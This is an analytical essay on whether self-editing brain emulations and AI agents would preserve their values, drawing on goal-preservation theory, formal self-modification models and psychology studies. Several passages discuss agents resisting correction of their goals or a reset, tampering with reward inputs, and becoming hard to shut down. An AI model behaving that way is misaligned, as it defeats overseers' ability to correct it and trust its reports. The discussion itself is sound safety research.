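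Hanson is right that perfectly stable values are the wrong baseline, since no human society has had them. But his tolerance of drift covers only changes of a roughly human kind. Human values have changed while the brain stayed much the same, which limited how far they could go, and an emulation that edited the circuits behind its motives could exceed those limits. Stronger selection doesn't guarantee a good result either. Hanson himself predicts in *On Evolved Values* that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will knowingly value having more descendants and little else, and he finds this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

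The best reply to the argument from competition is that emulations, or the societies they live in, could agree to limit competition. Bostrom doubts that they could prevent ruthless competitors from appearing, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He thinks it more promising to change the incentives, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds that keep them. A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, so he argues that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could make it work. A singleton could be anything from a democratic world government to a shared, self-enforcing moral code. A group of loyal copies might also agree to refuse the same edits, but it would face the same outside competition as a single country.

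Coordination would remove the reward for harmful edits, but it would do nothing about error or vagueness, and the minds that ran the singleton could drift too. In *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, which also featured Hanson, Mark Miller discussed a less centralised approach in which parties with different values cooperate voluntarily, so that nobody controls everybody else. But voluntary deals depend on each side having something to offer, and emulations that had refused every productive edit might eventually have very little to offer.

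## Why a coherent agent would protect its goals

Gandhi turns down the murder pill because he judges it by the values he has now. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost any sufficiently capable AI would protect its goals for the same reason, a tendency called goal preservation. An emulation with this tendency would refuse many of the edits that lead to value drift without being forced to.

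*Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a page on Omohundro's website, describes a chess robot that somebody wants to change so that it plays checkers too. The robot wants only to play chess, and it resists the change because it predicts that the changed version would spend some time on checkers and play less chess.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk transcript, Omohundro (2009) explained that a coherent agent would be careful about rewriting itself because a better algorithm would help it forever, but an accidental change to its goals would work against it for just as long. He expected these systems to study themselves closely and state their goals explicitly before changing anything. An emulation could not take this precaution without a theory of its own values.

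Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, limited the argument to final goals, because an agent will drop a subgoal when it learns of a better way to achieve its final goals. He also thought goal preservation could matter more than survival to software agents. An agent that can copy itself has little reason to care about any particular copy, as long as something goes on pursuing its goals.

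Omohundro and Bostrom both describe exceptions, in which an agent would have reason to change its goals. In Omohundro's oddest case, an agent wants the goal stored inside it to have a certain content, so the best way to satisfy the goal is to overwrite it. An agent might also delete part of a very complicated goal to save storage space, if it never expected to use that part. In a third case, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent deters its rivals by giving itself a desire for costly revenge and letting them see the change. In Bostrom's friendlier version, an agent that wants partners to trust it could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them verify the change. He adds that an agent may also have reason to change its goals because other people care what they are, or because it has goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate.

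According to the page on Omohundro's website, a system that had become very poor might also accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

The same page describes such situations as rare and artificial. They probably are for a machine whose only goal is chess, but several of them look ordinary for an emulation. Many people would like to be more patient or compassionate. And if Hanson is right that copying would push the wages of digital minds down to subsistence level, many emulations could be in the same position as the system that accepts payment to change its goals.

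### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

At each step, the agent in this model takes an action and then observes something. Its utility function represents what it wants by giving each step a score between 0 and 1, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. Its policy is a rule that picks the next action for any possible history. Its value function estimates how good it would be to follow a given policy from now on by adding up the expected scores, with less weight on later ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets these weights, so a score of 1 counts as 1 now, γ one step later and γ² two steps later. A perfect score at every step forever therefore adds up to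 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

Everitt and colleagues then let the agent rewrite itself. Along with each action, it chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step, and it can choose almost any. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1.

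To see how the three agents would evaluate this command, suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the agent's play now scores 0.6 a step. After typing the command, the agent would no longer care about chess, and its play would score only 0.1 a step by its old standard.

| Agent | Goals it judges by | Who it assumes will choose later moves | Value of leaving its goals alone | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
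| Hedonistic | those it will have at the time | makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present ones | its present self | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present ones | its changed self | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it judges each future moment by the goals it will have then, and its new goals will rate every moment as perfect. Everitt and colleagues proved that, in any world, an agent of this kind can never do better than to rewrite its goals in this way. Afterwards it may care about nothing, or only about staying in operation to enjoy its score, which could make it hard to stop. An emulation would be reasoning like this agent if it turned down its guilt because it would feel fine about everything afterwards.

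The ignorant agent sees no difference between the two options because it predicts the future as if its present self would keep making all the decisions. It does not want to change its goals, but it might do so by accident. Everitt and colleagues compare such accidents to a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its own computer.

The realistic agent does not use the command. If it did, its current move would still be worth 0.6, but every later move would be worth only 0.1, for a discounted total of 1.5. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later policy it actually uses will also choose perfectly by the original utility function. If a possible successor would choose worse in some situation that might arise, keeping the present policy would have a higher expected score, so a perfect chooser would not adopt that successor. Any successor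 it does adopt chooses just as well, so it rejects bad successors too, as does each later one. The agent may still change itself in harmless ways.

The short-sighted Gandhi who takes every pill falls between the ignorant agent and the realistic one. He foresees how a pill would change the way he treats other people, but not how it would change his response to the next offer.

The proof has limits that matter for emulations. Everitt and colleagues assume that the world does not react to the changes an agent makes to itself, so nobody can pay it to change. They also assume that it knows exactly what each change would do. Their realistic agent already chooses perfectly, so no edit could improve its choices. But emulations would edit themselves mainly in the hope of choosing or working better.

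Even where the theorem applies, an agent would protect bad goals as well as good ones. A realistic agent whose makers had given it the wrong utility function would resist their attempts to correct it. If they had designed the utility function to change as the agent learned, the agent would want to rewrite itself to stop learning. An emulation that reasoned this way might permanently fix its moral opinions as soon as it could. The theorem also does not rule out an agent tampering with the information that its utility function scores, for example by making the chess program report a win.

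### When the agent chooses slightly badly

Real minds don't choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model but allowed the agent small mistakes. Their main case is an agent that may choose any option whose value falls short of the best one by no more than a small amount ε. By step *t*, the loss in future value, averaged over the ways events might have gone, can be as large as

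min( ε / γ^(*t* − 1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

Here γ is again the discount factor, 1/(1 − γ) is the most the agent could collect from any point onward, and "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. If ε is 0, the loss is 0 at every step, which agrees with the theorem about perfect choosers.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit on the loss starts at 0.01, a thousandth of the most the agent could achieve (10), and grows about tenfold every 22 steps.

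| Step | Largest possible average loss of future value (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

By step 67 the agent may have lost everything. An agent that cared more about the future would decline more slowly. If γ were 0.99, a loss that again started at a thousandth of the maximum would take 689 steps to reach it.

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. Suppose that at each step it can press a green button, which scores 1, or a red button, which scores 0. It considers installing a successor that will press green for 66 steps and red forever after. Seen from the first step, the switch to red lowers the discounted score by only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or a little under 0.01. The agent tolerates losses of that size, so it may install the successor. An agent that kept its original standard and could not rewrite itself would reconsider at step 67, see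 that pressing red from then on would lose 10, and press green. But here the successor chooses at step 67, and the original agent built it to press red.

In this model, mistakes of knowledge are less dangerous than mistakes in choosing. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that always make the best choice given what they believe and value, but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or a discount factor that is too low. These agents can lose value, but the limit on their loss does not grow with time. With γ = 0.9, an agent whose utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. If its predictions are off by up to one percentage point instead, it can lose at most about 1.65. The agent keeps doing the best it can with nearly correct knowledge, and it never adopts a successor that looks worse to it.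 If an agent also makes mistakes in choosing, its losses can again grow with time.

For an emulation, this would suggest that a small error in copying someone's values might do only limited harm, as long as the emulation chose its self-edits perfectly. But the model leaves out the mistakes an emulation seems most likely to make. The agent in the model may be wrong about the world, but it always knows exactly how a self-edit will change the agent itself. An emulation that overlooked a self-edit's side effect on its friendships would be wrong about the edit, so the reassuring half of the result would not apply.

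The formula gives the worst-case loss. Tětek and colleagues show that some agents could lose about that much, but they do not claim that a typical one would. Their agent can make any change to itself at any step, nobody corrects it, and it runs indefinitely. It discounts the future at a constant rate, its score at each step stays between 0 and 1, and neither its goals nor the world rewards or punishes self-modification itself. It also doesn't reason explicitly about its own tendency to err, and they suggest asking whether an agent that did would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. Some of these assumptions fit emulations badly, since other people could intervene and many edits would be impossible. An agent that truly cared so little about the distant future would not regret the outcome, because the loss as judged from its starting point is never more than ε. The result matters for a mind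 that does care about the distant future but plans as though it didn't, perhaps because planning far ahead is too difficult.

### Trusting a successor

A feature of a mind is reflectively stable if the mind would choose to keep it when able to inspect and rewrite itself. The feature could be a goal, a way of reasoning, a sense of humour or a habit of checking edits twice, so reflective stability is a broader idea than goal preservation. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the realistic agent's goals are reflectively stable, but the hedonistic agent's are not.

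Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that a desirable feature will rarely be stable by itself. If an agent keeps one feature because of another, the first will last only if the second does. For example, an emulation might value its honesty mainly because it feels ashamed when it lies. It would then refuse any edit aimed at its honesty, but it might accept one that made it less prone to shame.

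To keep a feature, an agent must also judge whether its successor will keep it, and the successor may be cleverer than the agent. *Vingean reflection*, an entry on the discussion site Less Wrong, uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, so they could be confident that it was trying to win. An agent that wants to improve itself needs similarly general grounds for confidence in its successor, because a successor whose every decision it could predict would not be much of an improvement.

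Mathematical proof seems to offer the strongest grounds for trusting a successor, but *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes an obstacle. Suppose an agent will build a successor only if it can prove the successor is safe, and the successor will follow the same rule. The successor will act on whatever it proves, so the agent must first show that everything the successor can prove is true. If both use the same proof system, the agent must show that its own system never proves anything false. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove this about itself. The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor can trust only one with a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

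The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on the wider problem of how an agent could reason reliably about its later versions. Demski and colleagues follow up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that deal in probabilities instead of proofs. They show that certain such agents would not want to rewrite themselves. But one of their first results depends on assuming that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well. They admit that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the agent then trusts itself because it believes its decisions are good.

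An emulation would reason much as people do, without formal proofs, so Löb's theorem might never be a problem for it. But without proofs, it would struggle to be confident enough in its edits. In an online discussion, a researcher who worked on the obstacle the theorem poses asked one of its critics, Jacob Steinhardt, to imagine an emulation of himself making billions of mostly small changes in order to become superintelligent and save the world. The researcher expected that the emulation would either end up broken or with very different values, or realise how much confidence each change required and make far fewer of them. To keep the total risk from a billion edits below 1%, the average risk per edit would have to be below about one in 100 billion, and ordinary human judgement about brains is far less reliable than that.

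Steinhardt thought the case for studying Löb's theorem was too abstract and wanted concrete examples. He also noted that a program doesn't need to verify every possible change to itself, because it can pick changes that are easy to verify. This is a good reply for software. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* similarly proposes that every modification to a self-modifying program should come with a proof, so that people can prove things about the whole system. Verification helps much less with emulations. A proof could establish that an edit leaves a certain group of connections unchanged, but nobody can define mathematically what it would mean for a person's values to be unchanged.

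*Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a forum post, compares approving a successor to cooperating with a stranger whose mind is too complicated to understand fully. Some readers thought the creator had an advantage because it could see the successor's code and test it in a simulated world first. Another replied that every parent creates a mind whose goals they understand only vaguely. An emulation would gain little from seeing its successor's code until somebody could interpret it.

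### What lasts through deep change

All of these models treat some part of the agent as fixed, either a utility function or a decision rule. The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilt thinks that no such part of a very capable mind would stay fixed by default. He argues that such a mind must keep gaining new knowledge, which changes its basic concepts and methods as well as its opinions. Its goals also create strong pressure to change every part of it, since almost any part might serve them better in another form. A feature survives only if something about the feature causes the mind to keep it. Most features lack this, so anyone who wants a mind to go on not killing people needs to know which kinds of features last.

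Benson-Tilt gives the example of a program that constantly revises its beliefs using rules of probability that look permanent. He expects that a really capable mind would soon overhaul whatever its designers had thought of as its permanent architecture.

One reader doubted that even an extremely capable mind would think it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from scratch. Benson-Tilt replied that he did not know what would happen in the long run, but guessed that whatever determined the mind's ultimate effects would become stable in some important ways. Another reader found the steps about deep change and strong goals too unclear to assess. That criticism seems fair, because the argument provides no way to tell how deep a change is or how likely a given feature is to survive it. A third suggested that people could keep control of how an AI updates its goals, so the goals would not need to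 stay stable on their own.

Omohundro could reply that a mind would act to keep its goals in particular. But to protect a goal, a mind has to keep understanding it in the same way. One commenter mentioned a mind learning that "human" also applies to some artificial minds. An emulation devoted to protecting human beings might reach that conclusion quite soon, and its actions could then change a great deal without any edit to the goal itself. Benson-Tilt's argument is probably weak for an emulation that makes a few small edits and still thinks as people do, but it is stronger against the plan of augmenting an emulation until it is far more capable than any human, because that would require deep change.

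### Declining to improve

An agent that cannot be sure its successor will share its goals can also refuse to build one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that many AIs would refuse, because an improved AI would threaten its maker for the same reasons that advanced AI threatens people. It would be more capable and might have different goals.

Salib argues that an AI may fail to pass its goals to a successor even if it copies the formula that its makers used to reward it in training, because its goals may differ from what the formula rewards. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although the extra keys were useless. The AI had learned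 to pursue keys, and a successor trained with the same formula might learn a different goal again. The first AI could not simply copy its real goals across, because they would be spread over billions of numbers that it could not interpret. An emulation would have the same problem with its own brain.

Salib then asks in what order an AI would gain three abilities: seeing this danger, improving itself, and ensuring that an improved version shared its goals. He thinks seeing the danger is easiest, because most people can follow the argument, and that securing the successor's goals is hardest. If he is right, there would be a period when an AI could improve itself and knew the risk but could not remove it. A sensible AI would then wait. He predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People could still keep improving AI whatever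 the AIs preferred.

Some kinds of improvement look safer to Salib. An AI could make exact copies of itself, although copies with selfish goals would be rivals. It could also run on faster hardware, but he doubts that even this is harmless. He thinks a human brain emulation running at very high speed would almost necessarily become very different from the original person, because it would face different opportunities and find a slow world hard to deal with.

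Competition might force AIs to improve themselves even if each would prefer not to. Salib thinks they could perhaps agree to hold back by showing one another their code, provided they could understand it. Emulations could show one another their brains, but they could not tell from this whether a promise was sincere.

Omohundro, unlike Salib, expected AIs to improve themselves. He called self-improvement something like a force of nature, and thought that an AI given a revulsion to changing its own code would get around this by building other agents to do the work. Both agree that an agent wants its goals to survive, but they differ over how well it could check that an improved version still had them. Salib is more pessimistic, and for an emulation he seems right, at least until someone can identify values in a brain. A careful emulation would therefore have good reason to refuse a large enhancement.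 It is much less clear that the same caution would stop a series of small edits. Salib expects an AI to notice the danger of creating a far more capable successor with goals of its own, but an emulation that lowered the gain of one circuit by 2% would not appear to be doing that.

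## Whether a mind copied from a human would protect its values

The theorems about goal preservation describe agents with a fixed utility function. An emulation would start with the scanned person's mixture of motives, and people disagree about whether such a mind would protect its values.

Some people expect a mind copied from a human to protect its values because humans already do. Almost anyone offered a pill that would make them want to murder would refuse it, and a faithful copy of that person should refuse it too. In a 2025 online discussion, the proponent of a plan to align AI by training it into an emulation of one person expected that an emulation of any psychologically normal human would care at least a little about the original and try to keep them safe. In the proponent's view, if an enhanced successor stopped caring, the emulation would have made a mistake. The proponent conceded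 that an emulation would tend to drift away from the original over time unless somebody took steps to prevent it.

The opposing view is that a human has no single set of goals to protect. A man may want to be a patient father in the morning and to win by any means a few hours later, so his decision about an edit may depend on when he considers it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether future institutions could keep their values for millions of years, says that human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. Such a mind would have no master list of goals to check a proposed edit against.

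Forethought also notes that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy of a brain might pursue its own happiness. Gandhi refuses the pill for other people's sake, but someone who mainly wants to be happy has a reason to accept any edit that will leave the edited version happy, like the hedonistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model. Most people care about both their own happiness and other things, so the theorems don't establish what a copy of them would do.

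### Desires about desires

People often want to lose some of their desires and keep others. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained this with the idea of a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also have a second-order desire not to want one.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to resist it, and he wants to act on the second desire. His willing addict has the same craving but is happy with it, and would try to restore it if it faded. If they could edit themselves, the unwilling addict would delete the craving and the willing addict would save a copy of it. Frankfurt also described a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on and so would have no settled standard for choosing edits.

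On this account, an emulation could delete its craving for cigarettes and fiercely defend its honesty without inconsistency. But its second-order desires would run on the same simulated brain as its other desires, so an edit could change them too. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them, but doesn't want to act on it. An emulation could give itself that craving in a minute, but the craving might overcome its wish not to take the drug.

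### What people say they would change

*Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to enhance their own traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as feeling comfortable in company, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the full ranking of 19 traits. People ranked reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental, self-control in the middle, and empathy and kindness as the most fundamental. The worry participants mentioned most was authenticity.

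This reluctance disappeared when an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it. People became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. Riis and colleagues also found that people's moral views about an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

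An emulation with these attitudes would try to improve its concentration long before it changed its kindness. But it might accept an edit to its kindness if it believed the edit would bring out its real self, and it would be the one choosing how to describe the edit to itself.

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked which changes make someone a different person. In one experiment, 148 Americans each read one of five versions of a story about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after an accident. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that the recipient was still Jim. The average rating was 2.3 if his mind was unchanged, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 if he had lost his desires or the memories of his own life, and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience.

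Another of their experiments is closer to self-editing. They asked 209 Americans to imagine pills that would each permanently remove one trait and affect nothing else, and to rate from 0% to 100% how much each pill would change a person.

| What the pill removes | Average rated change to the person |
|---|---|
| Moral traits | 60.7% |
| Other personality traits | 51.8% |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% |
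| Memories | 39.2% |
| Perceptual abilities and traits | 37.7% |

These ratings measure how large a change seems to people, not whether they would refuse it. Losing one's empathy scored 64.3%, about the same as ceasing to be a jerk (64.0%). Removing psychopathy, which most people would presumably welcome, scored 73.6%, the highest of any moral trait. Participants gave similar scores to losing a craving for cigarettes (38.9%) and losing the desire to quit (36.4%). If people felt that their second-order desires were their truest ones, losing the desire to quit should have scored higher, though one pair of items is weak evidence.

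*The Moral Self and Moral Duties* reports growing support for the main finding, but also an objection from Starmans and Bloom that this research confuses being the same person with being similar. Someone who says that Jim isn't Jim anymore may only mean that he has changed a lot. An emulation would have a stronger motive to refuse an edit if it expected to be replaced by someone else than if it expected to survive with a rather different character.

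Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one (*Do People Want to Be More Moral?*). Another 958 people who knew them well answered the same questions about them. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness, even after the researchers accounted for people's current ratings on each trait. People generally wanted to improve most where they were weakest, but this pattern was weaker for moral traits. An emulation that had become less honest might therefore have little desire to become more honest again.

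*What's In It for Me?*, a set of preregistered studies in Britain, suggests that people leave their moral traits alone because they think they are already highly moral and that other improvements would do more for their happiness and goals, rather than because they want to protect those traits. The results ruled out the idea that people see moral traits as harder to change. Leach and Iyer (2023) similarly argue that the wish to be consistent and to think well of oneself can outweigh the wish to improve. A person who doesn't care to become more honest might still agree to become slightly less honest in return for a large enough benefit, but these researchers didn't offer anyone such a trade.

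People who want to change their personalities do change, but slowly. Reynolds (2020) cites a study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of the "Big Five", the broad traits psychologists use to describe personality. According to *Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* (2020), people with a strong wish to become more agreeable gained only about 0.05 standard deviations more in 16 weeks than people with an average wish. At that rate, a difference of one standard deviation would take about six years. An emulation that knew which circuits to edit could act on the same wish within a day, before the wish had time to fade.

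### Seeing the change coming

An emulation can't protect its values from a change it doesn't expect. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly recruited through a television show's website. They asked some people how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they would change in the next ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the recollections of 40-year-olds. In one study, they asked 2,717 adults about ten basic values, including success and security. People predicted less change in their values than people ten years older remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained among those over 50.

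A smaller experiment with 170 people measured the mistake in dollars. On average, people said they would pay $129 to see their present favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago in the coming week. An emulation that made a permanent edit to suit its present tastes could likewise be overestimating how long those tastes would last.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues had relied on people's memories instead of measuring actual change. They had partly met this objection with data from 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a scale of agreement where 1 means no change, the two tests scored 0.52. In their own sample, remembered change scored 0.51 and predicted change 0.65, so people's memories seemed about right and their predictions seemed to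 underestimate change. They had no such check for values.

Some of the apparent change between the two tests must also be measurement error, since people rarely fill in a questionnaire identically even when they haven't changed. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) corrects for this and estimates that personality scores correlate at 0.98 from one year to the next. Compounded over ten years, that gives a correlation of about 0.82, which would make people much steadier than the raw scores suggest.

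Later researchers followed the same people over time, but they studied satisfaction with life, which isn't a value. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that on average people's satisfaction changed more than they had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, found a similar result in the same American survey, with an average actual change of 0.97 points on a ten-point scale against a predicted 0.82. But they pointed out that only 36% of people had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. The bias also seems to vary by topic. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, laypeople typically underestimated changes in the Big Five in 90 to 100% of comparisons, but they underestimated changes in measures of self and identity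 in only 14 to 36%.

The evidence supports the view that people, on average, modestly underestimate how much they will change, though there are many exceptions. This bias is best established for personality. An emulation that had it would underestimate how much ordinary life would change it. It might also underestimate the effects of its edits to itself, but that is a guess by analogy.

Adults' values seem to change slowly when nobody edits them. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed a group of highly educated German peace activists and a representative sample of Germans, and concluded that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. Such long studies are rare, and *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that most of the longitudinal evidence covers three years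 or less. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* cites an eight-year study of 270 young adults that found "substantial stability" at an age when people often leave home, start work and marry.

These studies suggest that an emulation that never edited itself might keep roughly the same values for decades of subjective time, but they provide little evidence about whether it would do so for centuries.

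### Why human goals drift

Forethought lists four things that change people's goals: biological conditions such as starvation, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. It suggests that people respond to these because doing so helped their ancestors. Evolution gave humans a set of goals that tended to lead to descendants, rather than the explicit goal of leaving them, and the most useful set was probably different for the hungry and the well fed, or for the young and the old.

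*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* gives an overlapping list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which adds wars, economic crises and events such as marriage or retirement.

Software need not starve or grow old, so two of Forethought's causes could be absent in an emulation, but only if its makers left them out. A faithful model of a brain would respond to hormones, and somebody would have to decide what levels to supply. Holding them at the levels of a 30-year-old for 200 subjective years would prevent one kind of drift, but the emulation would also miss any changes in temperament that the original person would have had at 60.

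Social pressure could still change an emulation's values, and that pressure could be stronger if its employer also paid for its computing time. As Forethought explains, error correction can keep stored data exact for a very long time, but it can't prevent changes that arise when a program processes its data correctly. Learning something new could therefore occasionally shift a mind's values if they aren't separate from the rest of its thinking.

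Forethought suggests that people might modify emulations to drift less. That would itself mean editing how an emulation responds to arguments and to other people, and an emulation that could no longer be swayed by bad arguments might also stop listening to good ones. Such a modification would also do nothing about drift from self-editing.

### Looking back with approval

Drift might not matter much if people were right to welcome it. In the 2025 discussion, a commenter expected a fast-running copy to diverge quickly from its original, because the commenter's own values had changed in ten years. The plan's author replied that people usually endorse the way their values change.

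The commenter was sceptical, and guessed that about 70% of this feeling of endorsement was close to a tautology, because people naturally value what they now value. The commenter attributed another 20% to a habit of justifying past decisions, and only 10% to real consistency, meaning that the earlier self would have approved of the change if someone had described it beforehand. Nobody has measured these proportions, but the distinction is useful because only real consistency is evidence that the earlier self's values guided the change.

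The author found it hard to imagine hating the person he was 10 or 15 years ago, and felt protective towards him. The commenter could easily imagine being horrified by a future self after hundreds of years of drift. Both could be right, because people can be fond of an earlier self who would have been appalled by what they became.

The discussion then turned to four-year-olds, who would probably want their adult selves to spend far more on sweets and toys. The author replied that minds are much more stable once they mature, and that children may not be complete agents. Few adults would let a four-year-old veto their values, so the earlier self's approval can't be the only test of whether a change was growth. But an emulation that had greatly enhanced itself might see its original the same way, as an immature mind whose objections no longer counted.

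### Large changes and small ones

An emulation would probably strongly resist an edit that it recognised would make its morals much worse. It would probably resist much less if the edit was small, or if the moral change was a side effect of something it wanted.

The case for strong resistance rests on the reaction to the murder pill and on the surveys, in which people treated moral traits as central to who someone is and were reluctant to alter them with drugs. But a trait isn't protected just because people consider it central. Strohminger and Nichols's participants thought that ceasing to be anxious would change a person by 53.8%, slightly more than losing cherished memories of time spent with parents (53.4%). Yet anxiety is one of the traits that Sun and Goodwin's participants were more willing to change. An emulation could also accept large moral changes if they looked like improvements.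 Strohminger and Nichols cite earlier research in which people's own moral beliefs influenced whether they saw a moral change as part of someone's true self, so a devout emulation might remove its capacity for doubt and feel more like itself afterward.

Small edits would provoke less resistance because each would leave most of the trait in place. The pills in the survey removed whole traits, and Strohminger and Nichols note that people can regard someone who has partly changed as partly surviving. Losing a hundredth of one's empathy might therefore seem to matter very little. Indirect changes would be even harder to guard against. An emulation that would never delete its conscience might still reduce the dread that wakes it at night, even though some of that dread could be part of its conscience.

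None of these studies tested a series of small changes. Researchers could offer people imaginary pills that each removed 1% of a moral trait, pay them a little more for each one, and record where they stopped. They could also ask beforehand where people expected to stop. The answers still might not apply to the first emulations, because people who volunteer to have their brains scanned and copied may be unusually willing to change.

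## Editing one's own reward circuitry

An emulation could change its motives most directly by editing its valuation circuitry, the brain systems that assign reward, motivation and emotional weight. The extreme case is self-wireheading, obtaining reward directly instead of through whatever the reward used to track. For example, an emulation could give itself the reward it normally gets from seeing a friend without seeing the friend.

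### Three ways to change a reward

Computer scientists who model learning from reward use a quantity called the prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things went than expected:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the situation a mind was in, *s*′ is the situation it has moved to, and *r* is the reward it got on the way. *V* is the total reward it expects from a situation onward. As before, γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When δ is positive, the mind raises *V*(*s*) and becomes more inclined to repeat what it just did. When δ is negative, it does the opposite. When δ is zero, things went as expected and the mind learns nothing.

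Suppose an emulation gets 0.6 units of reward for each hour with friends, 0.5 for each hour of work and 0.3 for each hour of rest, and that its circuitry can't deliver more than 2 units an hour. If the hourly discount factor γ is 0.9, doing one thing forever is worth ten times its hourly reward. The table shows how three edits would change these totals.

| Activity | No edit | Add 1 to every reward | Fix every reward at 2 | Raise the reward for work to 0.7 |
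|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 6 | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| Work | 5 | 15 | 20 | 7 |
| Rest | 3 | 13 | 20 | 3 |

Adding 1 to every reward raises every total by 10, so the emulation still prefers time with friends over work by the same margin. At first, each hour with them is better than it expected, because δ is 1.6 + 0.9 × 6 − 6, or 1. Once the emulation has learned to expect a total of 16, δ returns to 0. If its mood depended on δ, the improvement would wear off and it might want another edit.

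Adding a constant bonus to every reward leaves an emulation's choices unchanged only if those choices don't affect how long the rewards continue. Suppose the bonus is 1 an hour, and the emulation discounts future rewards by 10% an hour. It can finish a dull job in an hour for a reward of 0.9 and then be switched off, or drag the job out forever at 0.05 an hour. Without the bonus, finishing is better, because it is worth 0.9 and dragging the job out is worth 0.5. The bonus raises those totals to 1.9 and 10.5, so dragging the job out becomes better. A happier emulation might therefore resist a reset that it would once have accepted.

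Fixing every reward at the maximum makes all three activities equally good, so the emulation has no reason to prefer one to another. It might still see its friends for a while out of habit, and an observer might not notice the change. It would be much like the hedonistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model after that agent rewrites its goals. Koene warns in *Embracing competitive developments* that a mind without a fixed purpose could become catatonically passive, end its own life or lose out to rivals.

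Raising only the reward for work redirects the emulation's choices, and a series of small edits could do this without any warning. Suppose work starts out 0.10 less rewarding than friends, and each edit raises its reward by 0.05. The first edit would not change the emulation's behavior, the second would make work and friends equally attractive, and the third would make it drop its friends for work.

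The model simplifies real brains by treating reward as one number, though brains seem to handle desire, pleasure and learning partly separately. It also assumes that preferences change only through learning, but hunger immediately makes food more attractive. And people can care about things that bring them no reward, such as what happens to their children after they die. The model is therefore a better guide to how edits would redirect an emulation's behaviour than to what the emulation would ultimately care about.

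### Animals and patients with a button

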